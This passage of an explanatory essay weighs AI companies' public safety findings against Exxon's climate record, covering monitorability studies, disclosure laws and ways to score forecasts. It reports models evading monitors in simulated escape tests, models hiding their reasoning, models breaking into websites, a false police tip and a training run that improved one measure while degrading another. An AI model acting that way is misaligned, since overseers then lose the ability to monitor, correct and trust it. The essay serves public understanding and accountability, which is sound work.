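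On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, reported results that point the same way. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models also got past a monitor more often when the monitor could see only their actions.

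The institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had set out in May how the means of overseeing AI were likely to weaken. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This resembles, on a small scale, the later check of Exxon's projections, with seven months between forecast and check instead of four decades. But the institute was checking its own forecast, and outsiders can judge whether the weakening was faster than expected only if the forecast stated a speed.

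### How independent are OpenAI and the institute?

This is the closest thing in AI to the agreement between Exxon and the academics. OpenAI would have preferred to find that its models were easy to monitor. The institute exists to study AI risks, so evidence of danger helps to justify its budget, as Michaels said of the agencies that fund climate research. If danger appeared only in the work of people whose jobs depend on it, OpenAI's researchers should have found less of it. The two groups also used different methods. OpenAI could examine how its models changed during training, while the institute tested nearly finished models. The institute had also started collecting its results before OpenAI's study came out.

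The two groups are closely connected, though. In July 2025 about 40 researchers published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called written reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to track it. They included Pachocki, Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote both of the institute's 2026 reports, and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote Google's account of its training error. The lead author, Tomek Korbak, worked at the institute at the time. He later moved to OpenAI and co-wrote its November study. Taylor and colleagues based their May forecast partly on interviews with 25 experts, some of them at frontier AI companies. Constantin points out that some people arguing over Astra also signed the 2025 paper.

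Exxon's modelling team had one professor as a consultant. In the AI case, researchers inside and outside the companies had already agreed in print about which risks to worry about and how to look for them, so they were likely to measure related things.

That makes it harder to rule out a shared mistake. For example, a model may answer a question without visible reasoning because it memorized the answer in training. If two groups of researchers both missed this, they would both report that models were getting better at unwritten reasoning when the models had only memorized more. Problems written after training ended can distinguish between the two explanations, no matter who writes them. Such tests would strengthen the case more than a report from a third group with the same background.

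### What the companies keep to themselves

The Exxon record consists largely of papers the company never meant to publish. The AI findings above are all public statements, which company staff had time to word carefully. Outsiders mostly have to rely on reporters to learn what is said inside the AI companies.

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful models they have built (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

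Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed in its reply that the tests went badly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed out that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

If the companies' public warnings were advertising, staff would probably be calmer in private, and by this account they are not. But worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and the two dozen sources are a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies. The sources were also anonymous, so nobody can tell how many had seen the tests themselves. Roger Cohen's 1982 letter to Exxon's science office is better evidence than these interviews because it has a named author, a date and a result that others could compare with later research.

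The public evidence is also lopsided. Outsiders can see what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and other mathematicians can read the proof. Outsiders have no comparable way to examine the tests of whether anyone can control such a model.

Companies do publish general assessments of risk. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that the models it was using that summer did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. The conclusion suits the company, so readers have to judge it on the supporting detail. Companies often have good reasons to redact some of that detail, such as keeping attackers from learning about a weakness. They could also redact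 a passage because it was embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell from the redaction which reason applied.

Former employees have accused AI companies of holding back research. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

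Meta's research on social media is a better documented case. Court filings that Reuters described in November 2025 allege that the company ended a research project after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

Neither case is about losing control of AI, which suggests that the findings a company most wants to hide are not necessarily the most frightening ones. A warning about superintelligence can make a product sound powerful, but a study showing that the product puts people out of work or makes them unhappy does not. If companies publish the warnings and hold back the studies, their published research will give a distorted picture of the risks even if all of it is honest.

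### How the records could come out

Exxon's early memos took almost 40 years to reach the public. Laws covering AI companies could shorten that wait, though under several of them the information goes to officials, not the public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A false tip to the police would probably not qualify. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which is close to what Mills's sources were talking about. These summaries are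 exempt from California's public records law.

To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Under the same rule, Exxon could have thrown away a 1982 memo by 1987, but reporters did not go looking until 2015.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 may matter more here. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting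 in 2028. An auditor with enough access could compare what a company published with what its staff had found, without waiting for a leak.

Investigators can also demand documents, as the Federal Trade Commission did from Anthropic and OpenAI in October. The commission generally has to keep such material confidential unless it brings a case. Congress can publish what it obtains more freely. A House committee subpoenaed ExxonMobil and other oil companies in 2021 and released some of their internal documents the following year.

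Lawsuits have done more than any other route to make Exxon's papers and the Global Climate Coalition's primer public, and they are starting to bring out AI companies' documents too. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public some of its founders' early emails. The filings about Meta's study came from a case brought by American school districts, among others. But lawyers ask for documents that help their clients, so the papers released this way will be disproportionately damaging, as they were with oil.

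Employees can also speak publicly about risks. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to cancel the shares they had earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after *Vox* reported it. SB 53 now protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, had worked on pretraining and might not have qualified. The law may therefore give the weakest protection to the staff with the least to gain from exaggerating a danger.

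### Nothing to read off a thermometer

Better disclosure would show what AI companies believed and when, but not whether they were right. Researchers could compare Exxon's projections with readings from thousands of thermometers every year and see how far off they were. Human extinction either happens or doesn't, so there is no similar yearly record to test a forecast against, and nobody would be left to confirm the forecast if it came true.

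The years in which it doesn't happen are worth very little as evidence. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and another thinks there is no chance at all. If everyone is alive ten years later, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is

0.9 / 1 = 0.9.

After a decade of observation, someone who began with even odds between the two researchers should give the pessimist a 47 per cent chance of having been right, a shift of only three percentage points. Exxon's critics and defenders could resolve far more of their disagreement using temperatures from the same period.

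Current AI models have plenty of faults, but a fault such as submitting a false tip is evidence only that a model sometimes does things it shouldn't. Predicting a catastrophe from such faults requires assuming that much more capable models will have similar ones, that nobody will notice or correct them in time, and that a model will be in a position to do irreversible harm. Each assumption is open to argument. Climate scientists had a formula for calculating the extra energy from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but no comparable formula converts the share of shortcuts a model leaves unmentioned into a probability of extinction.

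Evidence from good behaviour in tests has the same weakness. Google's training error produced a model that looked better on one measure while getting worse on another, and a company that relied on the first measure would have been wrongly reassured.

### What could be scored

Many of the claims leading up to the final prediction can be scored, even though the prediction itself cannot. The simplest are dated forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Unlike most forecasts, this one has a number and a date, but he did not specify whose code. Six months later it was arguably true of some teams at Anthropic and plainly untrue of programmers in general. A usable forecast would specify the test, the score and who decides the result.

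If forecasters give probabilities, there is a standard way to mark them. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a company gives an 80 per cent chance that its next model will pass a certain hacking test by June, and a 30 per cent chance that it will have to report a critical incident by then. If the model passes and there is no incident, the score is

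(0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065.

Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25. Comparing the two gives a skill score like the one for Exxon's projections:

1 − 0.065 / 0.25 = 0.74, or 74 per cent.

Two forecasts are too few to show how accurate a company's predictions are, but a company that made 50 a year would soon have a track record. Exxon could not make the climate match its projections, but an AI company could cheat by training its model for the test it predicted the model would pass, or by delaying a release to make a forecast come true. Someone outside the company should therefore choose and run some of the tests.

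OpenAI's November study, which links a model's perplexity to its ability to solve problems without writing, could become a forecast of this kind with little extra work. Before training its next model, the company could predict the model's perplexity and the resulting score, with a margin of error. If the institute then ran the same test on problems that OpenAI had not seen, the result would count for or against the company's researchers and would be more independent than anything the two have published so far.

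A November 2026 proposal suggests what companies might report regularly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks the monitoring of written reasoning into a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor actually catches the harm, and gives each one an indicator. All five have to hold. If each held in 95 per cent of cases, and they failed independently, the whole chain would hold in only

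0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent.

In practice one fault can show up in several indicators, so the true figure could be higher. Publishing all five for every model would reveal a decline early, along with roughly where it began.

Incidents are hard to score because companies that search harder will find more, and a simple ranking would make them look worse. Anthropic's total rose from three to four in August because the company searched again and found a case from January. It would help to record each incident under the date it happened, along with how many transcripts the company searched and how many of those involved a model with internet access. Most of the 481 million transcripts in which Anthropic found its four cases may have offered no opportunity for a break-in, so the overall rate may understate how often models break in when they can.

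A worse problem arises if OpenAI and the institute are right, because companies will miss more incidents as models become harder to monitor. A falling count could then mean that models are behaving better or that companies are detecting less of their misbehaviour. Temperature records did not have this problem, because warming did not make thermometers less reliable. To account for missed incidents, testers could plant known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts and publish the share that the monitors catch. If monitors catch 80 per cent of the planted cases one year and 40 per cent the next, the same number of detected incidents implies about twice as many real ones, provided that the planted cases resemble the real ones.

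If a company made such forecasts accurately for several years, its warnings about larger risks would deserve to be taken more seriously. Those warnings could still be wrong, just as a climate model can correctly predict 40 years of warming but be wrong about what happens once the oceans have fully responded. The AI findings currently compare with Exxon's projections roughly as follows.

| Test | Exxon's projections | Anthropic on real websites | Google's training error | OpenAI on unwritten reasoning |
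|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to the company? | Yes, especially from the late 1980s | Yes, though others already knew | Slightly; it also supports Google's policy | Yes, though the question was already public |
| Reached independently? | Partly; climate sensitivity came from academics | Anthropic investigated itself; affected agencies can confirm some of it | Partly; a different model from OpenAI's, but the result was known | Partly; the UK institute ran its own tests, but the researchers are closely connected |
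| Recorded before the outcome? | Yes, by up to four decades | No, it describes past events | The general warning was, the figures were not | Yes, for models still to come |
| Precise enough to score? | Yes, in °C per decade | Only as a count, with names withheld | Exact figures, from one training run | A clear direction, which could be turned into numbers |
| What could prove it wrong? | Measured temperatures | Fuller records of the incidents | A similar run with a different result | Future models that need to write more of their reasoning |
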